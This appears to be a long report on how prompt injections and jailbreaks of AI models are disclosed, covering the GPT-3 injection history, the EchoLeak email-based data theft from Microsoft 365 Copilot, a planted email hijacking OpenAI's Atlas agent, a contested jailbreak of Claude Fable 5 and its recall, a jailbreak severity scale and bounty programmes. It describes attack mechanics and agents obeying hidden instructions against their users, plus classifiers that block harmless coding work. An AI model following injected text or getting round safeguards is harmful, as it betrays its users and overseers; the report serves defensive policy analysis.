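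Preamble dates its own publication to 22 September. Jon Cefalu, who says he discovered the flaw, wrote in a comment under Schneier's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022) that Preamble published because the flaw was in the news and people were already using the attack.

Outside accounts only partly confirm this history. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, written for the security firm NCC Group, also says that Cefalu reported the flaw in May, but cites Preamble's page as the source. *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Preamble's staff and a researcher at Tufts University, is better evidence. It mentions a report to OpenAI and was submitted on 5 September, about a week before Goodside's posts, so Preamble did not make up the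 report after the flaw became famous. But the paper does not date the report, and the date of 3 May depends on Preamble's own records.

The paper also printed the wording of the attack, so the attack was public before Goodside posted anything, although Preamble's page gives a later date for the disclosure.

### What four months of silence achieved

The silence gave OpenAI time to look for a fix, but the flaw was still there when other researchers found it. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* explains that there was no quick, easy fix for GPT-3. The flaw could hardly have stayed secret much longer, because anyone who could type a sentence in English might discover the attack by accident.

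Secrecy also had little harm to prevent, because in 2022 GPT-3 could not browse the internet, open company files or control a computer. An attacker could make it write something offensive or mislabel a text, but could not use it to steal anyone's email.

Meanwhile, companies were paying to build products on GPT-3 without knowing that a user could take over those products. Preamble had told only OpenAI, though Branch and colleagues also tried the attack on three models from Google and Facebook and reported success rates of 42.5% to 67.5%. Earlier publication would have warned some of these companies, but not all of them would have acted on the warning. The recruitment start-up, for example, released its bot after Goodside's posts had spread.

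### Bargury's objection to private reports

By 2025 AI companies were selling *agents*, models that can act for a user by sending email, visiting websites or running programs. Some of these companies asked researchers to report successful prompt injections privately. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity works on agent security, objected to this practice in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (April 2025).

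Bargury argues that a company can block the reported prompt, but somebody will find another that works, often on the same day. If the company then calls the flaw fixed, customers may feel safe giving the agent more access. An attacker who takes control of an agent can do anything its user has allowed. Bargury therefore attributes the risk to a design choice. A developer who lets an agent open any website accepts more risk than one who restricts it to a few, and customers need to know which choice the developer made. Public demonstrations help customers understand what could go wrong.

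Bargury would treat prompt injections like malware. When security researchers find a new virus, they quickly publish its *hash* rather than privately reporting the virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. The hash is a short code computed from the file that lets others recognise a copy. He still thinks vulnerability reports are appropriate when a company has unknowingly made a risky choice, but he wants them to describe the agent's architecture rather than a single prompt.

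One weakness of the comparison with malware is that a hash identifies only an exact copy, and attackers can reword an injection in endless ways. Publishing the whole prompt would let defenders test their products, but attackers could use it too. Bargury gives no figures for how often a new prompt replaces a blocked one.

A later case shows another way private reporting can fail customers. The researcher Aonan Guan took over coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft by hiding instructions in text on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* criticises the companies' response. Anthropic paid Guan $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum. But according to daily.dev's summary of the story, none of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier, so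 people using older versions got no warning.

### EchoLeak, an injection with a fix

Companies can repair some injection flaws, because many attacks also depend on ordinary software around the model. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, answers an employee's questions using the emails and files that the employee can open. Researchers at the start-up Aim Security spent about three months working out how it operated and found that an outsider could steal data by sending the employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could read the email, follow the instructions and write an answer that sent confidential data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft had filters for injected instructions and for links, as well as limits on which sites the application could contact, but the attack got past them all.

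Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found related problems in May and then completed the repair on its own servers. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that customers had nothing to install, so Microsoft issued its advisory only for transparency. Both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. Aim co-founder Adir Gruss said that five months was very long for such a repair. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he attributed the delay partly to the time needed to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

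*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) concludes that coordinated disclosure prevented harm. It may have, but nobody knows whether an attacker would have found the flaw in those five months. The case for an embargo was still strong, because finding the attack had taken specialists months and Microsoft could protect every customer at once. PHP's developers, by contrast, had to rely on millions of website owners to install a fix.

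Copilot remained vulnerable to prompt injection after the repair. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began removing certain links and images from incoming messages and reportedly gave customers options to restrict Copilot's use of outside email. An email may still mislead the model, but the attacker needs another way to get the data out. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He expects more such attacks wherever a system has access to private data, reads text from attackers and can send data out.

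Microsoft could have given its customers that general warning in January without revealing anything about Aim's method. Customers with especially sensitive files could then have kept outside email away from Copilot until the repair was ready. Gruss also feared that other companies' agents had similar flaws and hoped publication would prompt those companies to act, but the embargo delayed their warning until June.

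### Can anyone solve the problem?

David C sees a good chance that developers will never stop prompt injection as thoroughly as they can SQL injection. He advises companies to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage with ordinary software rules that the model cannot override. For instance, while a model is reading a stranger's email, it should have no more power than the stranger. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do without a language model for that task.

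Two weeks after his article, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". OpenAI had trained a model to attack Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, and used the successful attacks to improve the agent. In one attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI published this example and advised users to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need and to give it specific tasks rather than telling it to do whatever their emails require.

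The attacking model could also read the agent's step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. OpenAI considers this access an advantage over them, but the advantage may be smaller than it hoped, since Panfilov and colleagues later recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models.

By March 2026 the most effective attacks had come to resemble con artists' stories. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email, reported by outside researchers, that worked half the time in tests. Filters usually miss such messages because they would have to recognise a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore added a check that either blocks ChatGPT from sending information from a conversation to a third party or asks the user first. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* had already objected that the company's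 comparison with scams shifts responsibility to users, because people can learn to recognise a scam but only OpenAI can fix its model.

Nobody had announced a complete solution by the end of 2026. In June Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, acknowledged in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that developers still had work to do. In August the NCSC urged companies to supervise their agents, restrict their access and run them in closed-off environments called sandboxes (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). Even a company selling an agent platform said in December that no vendor could honestly promise to catch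 every injection (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*).

Models have become harder to fool, but attackers have also become more active. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic said in 2026 that one of its newer models resisted prompt injection better than Claude Opus 5. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that detections of hidden instructions by the security company Check Point rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Some of that rise may reflect better detection or wider use of agents.

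### What to publish when no fix is coming

Prompt injection is a *class* of weakness, which people can describe without supplying an attack. The exact email that got past Copilot's filters is an *instance*. A recruiter who knows about the class can have a person check each CV before anyone acts on the model's score. Publishing the exact line that manipulated the model would hardly improve that precaution, and other candidates could copy it. The developer needs the instance to find out which safeguard failed and to train the model against similar text.

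To limit an agent sensibly, customers also need its developer to tell them whose text it reads, which files it can open and what it can do without asking. Bargury wants a similar disclosure of architecture, and a developer can provide this information without publishing a working attack prompt.

In the yardstick from the start of this report, repair includes any harm that users prevent by limiting an agent. Suppose uptake is 0.9 and unaided discovery is 0.8, because the attack needs only plain English. Publishing the class of attack then lowers expected harm if users prevent more than about 11% of the harm, and switching off one dangerous permission might be enough. Attackers are much less likely to discover an elaborate instance such as EchoLeak unaided, so publishing it lowers expected harm only if the repair is nearly complete. Customers are unlikely to manage that before the developer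 has fixed its software.

The usual argument for an embargo is that the developer needs time to write a fix. That argument therefore still holds for an instance like EchoLeak and, more weakly, for a prompt that the developer can train against. A few weeks of secrecy keep the prompt from people who could copy it but not invent it, though skilled attackers will probably write their own. The embargo needs a fixed end date, because waiting for a complete fix could keep the report secret forever.

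Keeping a whole class of flaws secret would make sense if attackers were unlikely to discover it and users could do nothing to protect themselves. Neither was true of prompt injection in 2022. Developers had not yet connected most language models to email and company files, and could still have designed their products around the flaw. David C warns that prompt injection may repeat the history of SQL injection. Websites connected their pages to databases before most had protected them, attacks peaked around 2010, and safer designs became normal only after a decade of break-ins.

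## The reported jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In a *jailbreak*, a user prompts a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. The user is the attacker, unlike in a prompt injection, where the attacker works against the user. In June 2026, Amazon told the US government about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released two days earlier. Within about a day, the government restricted the model so severely that Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Users regained access in July.

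### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic fitted Fable 5, the version for everyone else, with *safety classifiers*, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests and answers.

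On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials to share a report on how its researchers had got past those safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites several news reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself. These accounts rest mostly on unnamed sources, but they agree that the warning came from Amazon and reached senior officials directly.

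Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The models were still running when a formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Trump had approved the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

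Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order used export law, which can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including customers abroad, foreign residents of the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that the US government had apparently never before forced a commercial AI product offline.

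Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the exemption also covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. It did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters and cited by DW, Lutnick said he had acted after Anthropic agreed to measures that included actively looking for security risks and dealing with them.

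### What the companies and the government say

Amazon has explained very little. Its spokesperson said governments often ask it for advice on security risks and that "we don't share the details of these discussions". An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the new model, but Nolan could not establish whether Amazon had tested the model at the government's request or on its own initiative. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so the shutdown hurt Amazon too.

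Anthropic disputed the order the day it arrived, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was behind the order. It said the report showed Fable 5 identifying a few minor flaws that were already public. Anthropic called the bypass narrow, unlike a *universal jailbreak*, which works across a wide range of harmful requests and which no tester had yet found for Fable 5. It argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, no leading developer could release a new model.

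By 30 June Anthropic had disclosed that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from its first statement. It had also given the same tasks to other models. Several found the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models.

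The administration objected to both the flaw and Anthropic's response to it. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Lutnick's letter instead cited fears that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

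Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though it could not learn what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on disclosing software flaws, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one request about the code's security but carried out another that defenders make every day, and the researchers did several further steps by hand. She concludes that the report describes ordinary defensive work and no real bypass. Her credentials are strong, but Anthropic chose her, and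 she believed she was the only outside expert to have read the report.

If weaker models can find the flaws Amazon used in its tests, Fable 5's answers gave an attacker nothing they could not get elsewhere. But those flaws were known or planted and may be easy to find, so the comparison with weaker models does not show what the technique could have achieved on difficult code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to a Mythos-class model. To check that, a tester would have to use the technique on flaws that weaker models miss.

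An administration official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. He was comparing the most the models could do, while Anthropic was comparing what they had done in one report. Both comparisons can be accurate. If the technique gave access only to abilities that Kimi K2.7 offers anyone, attackers could switch to Kimi during the suspension, which then achieved almost no repair by the yardstick from the start of this report. If it gave access to Mythos-level abilities, switching off the model removed a real danger. In either case, the yardstick doesn't count what defenders lost. Moussouris and other security professionals asked Lutnick in an open letter to lift the controls for defenders' sake.

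### A repair that blocks some honest work

Moussouris wrote during the suspension that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse at defence. Within three weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the rare answers that still get through may lack the detail an attacker would need.

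Moussouris was partly right, because the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, as a "safety margin". These safeguards against attackers also hindered outside testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published during the suspension, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, it did so 100% of the time.

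The block rate applies to only one technique. Wu's retrained KataGo also beat the original adversary but then lost to new ones, and a classifier can likewise block a known technique and miss new ones. According to the Resilient Cyber newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Anthropic accepts that some jailbreaks will always exist and aims to make the serious ones hard to find.

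The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree both versions are "extraordinarily strong". If so, specialists in the department that restricted Fable 5 thought well of its launch safeguards. But this is Anthropic's summary of their view, and Anthropic does not attribute the 99% figure to them.

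The suspension also changed the usual order of disclosure. Under an embargo, a product remains in use while its flaw is kept secret. Here Anthropic and Moussouris described the technique publicly while nobody could try it on Fable 5, and the model had a defence against it when it was restored. Few products could be repaired this way, because their users would not tolerate losing them for 19 days.

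### Publishing what the classifiers block

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should stop. Deciding what to stop is difficult because most security skills are *dual use*, meaning that attackers and defenders both need them. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, taking stolen data out of a network | Block |
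| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's system with permission, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

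These classifiers do not cover some subjects, such as scams without malware, cheating in games and collecting data from websites. Other classifiers cover some of these.

Anthropic separates low from high risk according to what other models can do. It wants Fable 5 to find and fix any flaw that many widely available models could find, since attackers could use those models even if Fable 5 refused to help defenders. It blocks Fable 5 from searching for very complex flaws, which otherwise only top experts can identify. The boundary between low and high risk will therefore change whenever competitors release better models.

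A security firm that breaks into clients' systems to test them can learn from the list that Fable 5 will refuse much of its work, and choose another tool. An attacker can learn which tasks Anthropic tries to stop, and may try to disguise a blocked task as an allowed one. Attackers could learn much of this by experimenting, but Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, so experiments might expose them, while reading a public page does not. The list does not show how a classifier reaches its decisions or which wording it misses, and Anthropic says the rules may change.

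### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity when they argued about whether this one was serious. Software companies score ordinary flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). On 30 June Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft an equivalent for jailbreaks. It published the draft soon afterwards as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale.

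The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already do as much | Output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
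| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The capability gain axis concerns skill at hacking, so a jailbreak scores high if its output is useful even to professional hackers. Ease of weaponization concerns how much prompting skill an attacker needs to use the jailbreak once they know the technique. A jailbreak could therefore produce expert-level attacks but still require an expert in language models to operate it.

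If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, whatever its other properties. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4. An example of a database attack that appears in common tutorials is CJS-0.

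Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They can raise it when the sum understates the danger, for instance when a narrow jailbreak scores low on breadth but uncovers a critical flaw in software that millions of people use. Anthropic also allows an increase when no fix will be available soon, or when attackers could combine the jailbreak with another. Because companies apply the scale to their own products, the ban on lowering the level prevents a developer from adding up the points and then arguing for a lower level. The developer could still give low scores on each axis.

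### How disclosure changes the score

Discoverability is one of the axes, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its official severity rating. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that helps with several kinds of attack but takes some skill to use. She at first tells only the developer, then posts it on a public forum a month later. The points and cut-offs in this example are invented, with totals of 4 to 6 rated CJS-2 and totals of 7 to 9 rated CJS-3.

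| | Held in confidence | Posted publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 8 |
| Level | CJS-2 | CJS-3 |

Her post did not change the jailbreak, and ease of weaponization stays at 1 because that axis already assumes the attacker has the technique. But if each level is, say, five times as serious as the one below, her post has still made the jailbreak five times as serious.

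Posting a jailbreak does not always raise its level. If the first total had been 4, the post would have raised it to 6 and left the level at CJS-2. A jailbreak that anyone could stumble on already has the full score for discoverability, so announcing it adds nothing to the total. If the capability gain is zero, the level stays at CJS-0 however widely the technique is known. The yardstick gives a similar result in these cases, because publication does less harm when unaided discovery is already likely. But the scale does not account for any repair that publication leads to.

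Severity can also fall without anyone fixing the model, as attackers' other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model could have found the flaw then, when by assumption no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell today scores zero, because every scanner detects it.

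This is the right comparison for an attacker choosing between tools, but it also lets the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. If a competitor released a model as capable as Fable 5 with no safeguards, many jailbreaks of Fable 5 would drop to CJS-0. Two developers with weak safeguards could each cite the other's model as proof that their own jailbreaks were harmless. Shevlane and Dafoe objected to the same reasoning from researchers who justify publishing by saying that somebody else soon will.

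If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would score zero for capability gain. Anthropic gave that account before it published the scale, so its choice to stop scoring when capability gain is zero looks convenient. But the rule also makes sense, because an attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak that only reproduces what he already has.

### Who should do the scoring

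Resilient Cyber's main objection is that outsiders will doubt the scores if AI companies maintain the scale for their own models, as they would if software vendors alone graded their own flaws. Resilient Cyber's author would prefer an organisation such as OWASP to maintain the scale. OWASP has been developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, and he is a founding member of that project, so he has an interest too.

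He also warns against relying on a single number. Companies used CVSS scores for years to decide which flaws to fix first. He cites research that found this no better than choosing at random, because the scores do not reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or what they could reach with it. The CJS scale has a similar gap, because a jailbreak would get the same score in a customer-service chatbot as in an agent that controls a company's servers, where it is far more dangerous.

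*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, fills part of that gap. Its test also has four axes, three of which resemble Anthropic's: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for one reply, a whole conversation or a long agent task. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to assess each reported jailbreak. They would reproduce it, try it on other companies' models, and decide how to publish it safely. The government could then choose a proportionate response, from a patch to identity checks to a shutdown.

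*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS that covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The system may spare developers from translating between rival scales. The objection about ownership remains, because the Forum is an industry body.

### What the next person to find a jailbreak will expect

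The government did not recall Fable 5 over two other reports of jailbreaks. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed one by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in its own published description of the model. The institute's testers took hours to develop it for single replies and days to extend it to agents. Around the launch, a researcher publicly claimed to have broken the model's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that he had not bypassed its classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*.

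The difference may have been what Amazon found, who found it, whom they called, or how Anthropic reacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for military contractors after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order.

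The episode is encouraging for researchers whom developers tend to brush off. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers dispute the severity of findings and set their own timetables for fixing them. After the recall, Anthropic produced a new classifier in under three weeks, opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks and promised round-the-clock monitoring of its reporting channels. Shapiro and Siegel described similar pressure on the owners of nuclear plants, although it came from published reports rather than a private call, as it did here.

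People with other motives could use the same power. A company that wants a competitor's model off the market now knows that a call to Washington might achieve this, at least for a few weeks. Amazon is a poor example because it has a stake in Anthropic. Axios does not name the other companies that called, so the public cannot judge what they stood to gain.

Researchers who want a narrow jailbreak fixed have a reason not to report it. A security tester who depends on Fable 5 might report one and find that she, her clients and every user abroad have lost the model. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could also discourage AI companies from being open with the government. To get the model back, Anthropic promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks. That promise will be harder to keep if any such notice could lead to another recall.

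Uncertainty about the government's powers makes the problem worse. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether export law lets the government decide who may use an AI system. One person told Axios that the result was in effect a licensing system, and an official said that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration before release. Developers and researchers could not look up how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act.

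A published threshold, such as a recall only at CJS-4, would make the consequences of a report easier to predict. But it would also give developers a reason to argue for a lower score and competitors a reason to argue for a higher one, and a researcher with a grievance could raise the score by posting her jailbreak online. The draft already has a milder version of this problem. Anthropic plans to match its response to the severity score, and a jailbreak scores lower on discoverability when a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A researcher who follows coordinated disclosure may therefore wait longer for a fix than one who publishes the jailbreak.

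## How outside researchers report and publish jailbreaks

Coordinated disclosure starts with a private report to the developer, but a researcher who has found a jailbreak may have nowhere to send the report. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. xAI's bounty programme excludes problems with its models' answers and refers researchers to an email address. Barton-Cooper sent screenshots of several harmful answers to that address, including step-by-step guidance for building a chemical weapon, with the dangerous parts blacked out. He received only an automatic reply.

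Barton-Cooper told this story in August 2026, in the essay he wrote with Gleave. Although Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many leading developers before release, the two had to write to personal contacts to get their findings to the right teams. A researcher without such contacts depends on whatever reporting route the developer offers.

### The routes at each developer

The table shows the routes that Barton-Cooper and Gleave described.

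| Developer | Route for jailbreaks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private bounty programme for biological risks | OpenAI chooses the participants, who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) | Bounty programme | Anthropic chooses the participants, who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic (cyberattacks using Fable 5) | Open reporting programme | Anyone can report, without payment or a confidentiality agreement |
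| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No promise of action |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Email address | No promise of action |
| Meta | None, since its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | |

Google's feedback button lets a user mark an answer as unsafe, but Google doesn't confirm that it has received the complaint. On the legal form, the user explains why the answer is unlawful in their country. Both are for complaints about a single answer, and neither gives a researcher anywhere to describe a method that could produce thousands of such answers. According to *FLARE-AI*, Google's bounty programme for AI flaws does accept reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, but it sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere.

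OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer five questions about biological dangers, in a new chat and without triggering moderation. OpenAI invited testers it already trusted and took applications from 23 April. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into an ongoing programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want such programmes to run all year, and this one now does. But a jailbreak that produces instructions for a conventional bomb, or answers only four of the five questions, doesn't qualify for the main prize, though OpenAI may pay a smaller amount for a partial success.

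Anthropic has also used bounties to test safeguards before releasing them. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in a classifier system that the public could not yet use. This kind of bounty does not help someone who accidentally discovers a jailbreak in a released model.

Reporting can also be legally risky. To confirm a jailbreak, a researcher has to get harmful answers from the model, which breaks most developers' rules for users. Many companies promise not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in good faith, which is known as a *safe harbour*. But developers often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, so a researcher can't be sure the promise covers her.

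### What the confidentiality agreements forbid

OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers every prompt, model answer, finding and communication. Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's express consent. These agreements have no end date, whereas an ordinary embargo ends after a few months and usually lets the researcher warn other affected companies privately.

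Developers have good reason to want secrecy until they have blocked a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks. Once the developer has blocked the jailbreak, this danger mostly disappears for that model. But harmful answers the model has already given remain dangerous, because instructions for growing a pathogen still work after the model stops giving them.

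The agreement that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would still cover harmful answers and complete prompts, but researchers could describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They could also tell governments and any other developers whose models have the same weakness.

Warning other developers matters most when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. A researcher who submits one to OpenAI's programme may not be free to report it to Google, because the agreements do not clearly permit this. Once OpenAI blocks the jailbreak, most of the remaining danger is to users of the other models, so an agreement that stops the researcher from warning those developers protects OpenAI's reputation at the expense of public safety. OpenAI could pass on the warning itself through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to share such information. Barton-Cooper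 and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use this arrangement.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks shows that a developer can work with looser terms. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the looser terms to political pressure after the suspension of Fable 5, rather than to the relative danger of cyberattacks and weapons. Anthropic may also have had a security reason. Programmers can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model finds, but nobody can protect people from a new pathogen in the same way. That would justify keeping the model's answers secret, but it would not justify forbidding a researcher to mention that she had found a jailbreak that Anthropic has since fixed.

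Strict terms may drive away people who could help. Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert who defended Fable 5, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company about its own faults. Programmers on Hacker News complained that participants in OpenAI's contest had no recourse if the company rejected a submission. One was interested in the subject but wrote that the agreement was a lot to ask. These few comments don't show how many skilled testers stay away. People who refuse to sign can still post their jailbreaks on X, and many do. Anthropic has warned that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

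### Developers as their own examiners

A developer that runs a bounty program also decides whether a jailbreak is serious enough to deserve a payment. Participants in the OpenAI and Anthropic programs cannot see the grading rules. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to grade jailbreaks as less serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a jailbreak one developer puts in its top category might hardly interest another, although they give no example.

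Anthropic's severity scale for cyber jailbreaks at least lets outsiders see the reasoning behind a grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published rules for biological and other dangers too, detailed enough for a specialist to apply. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include each such case in published statistics. Outsiders could then see how often a developer overruled the experts, though grading could still be unfair.

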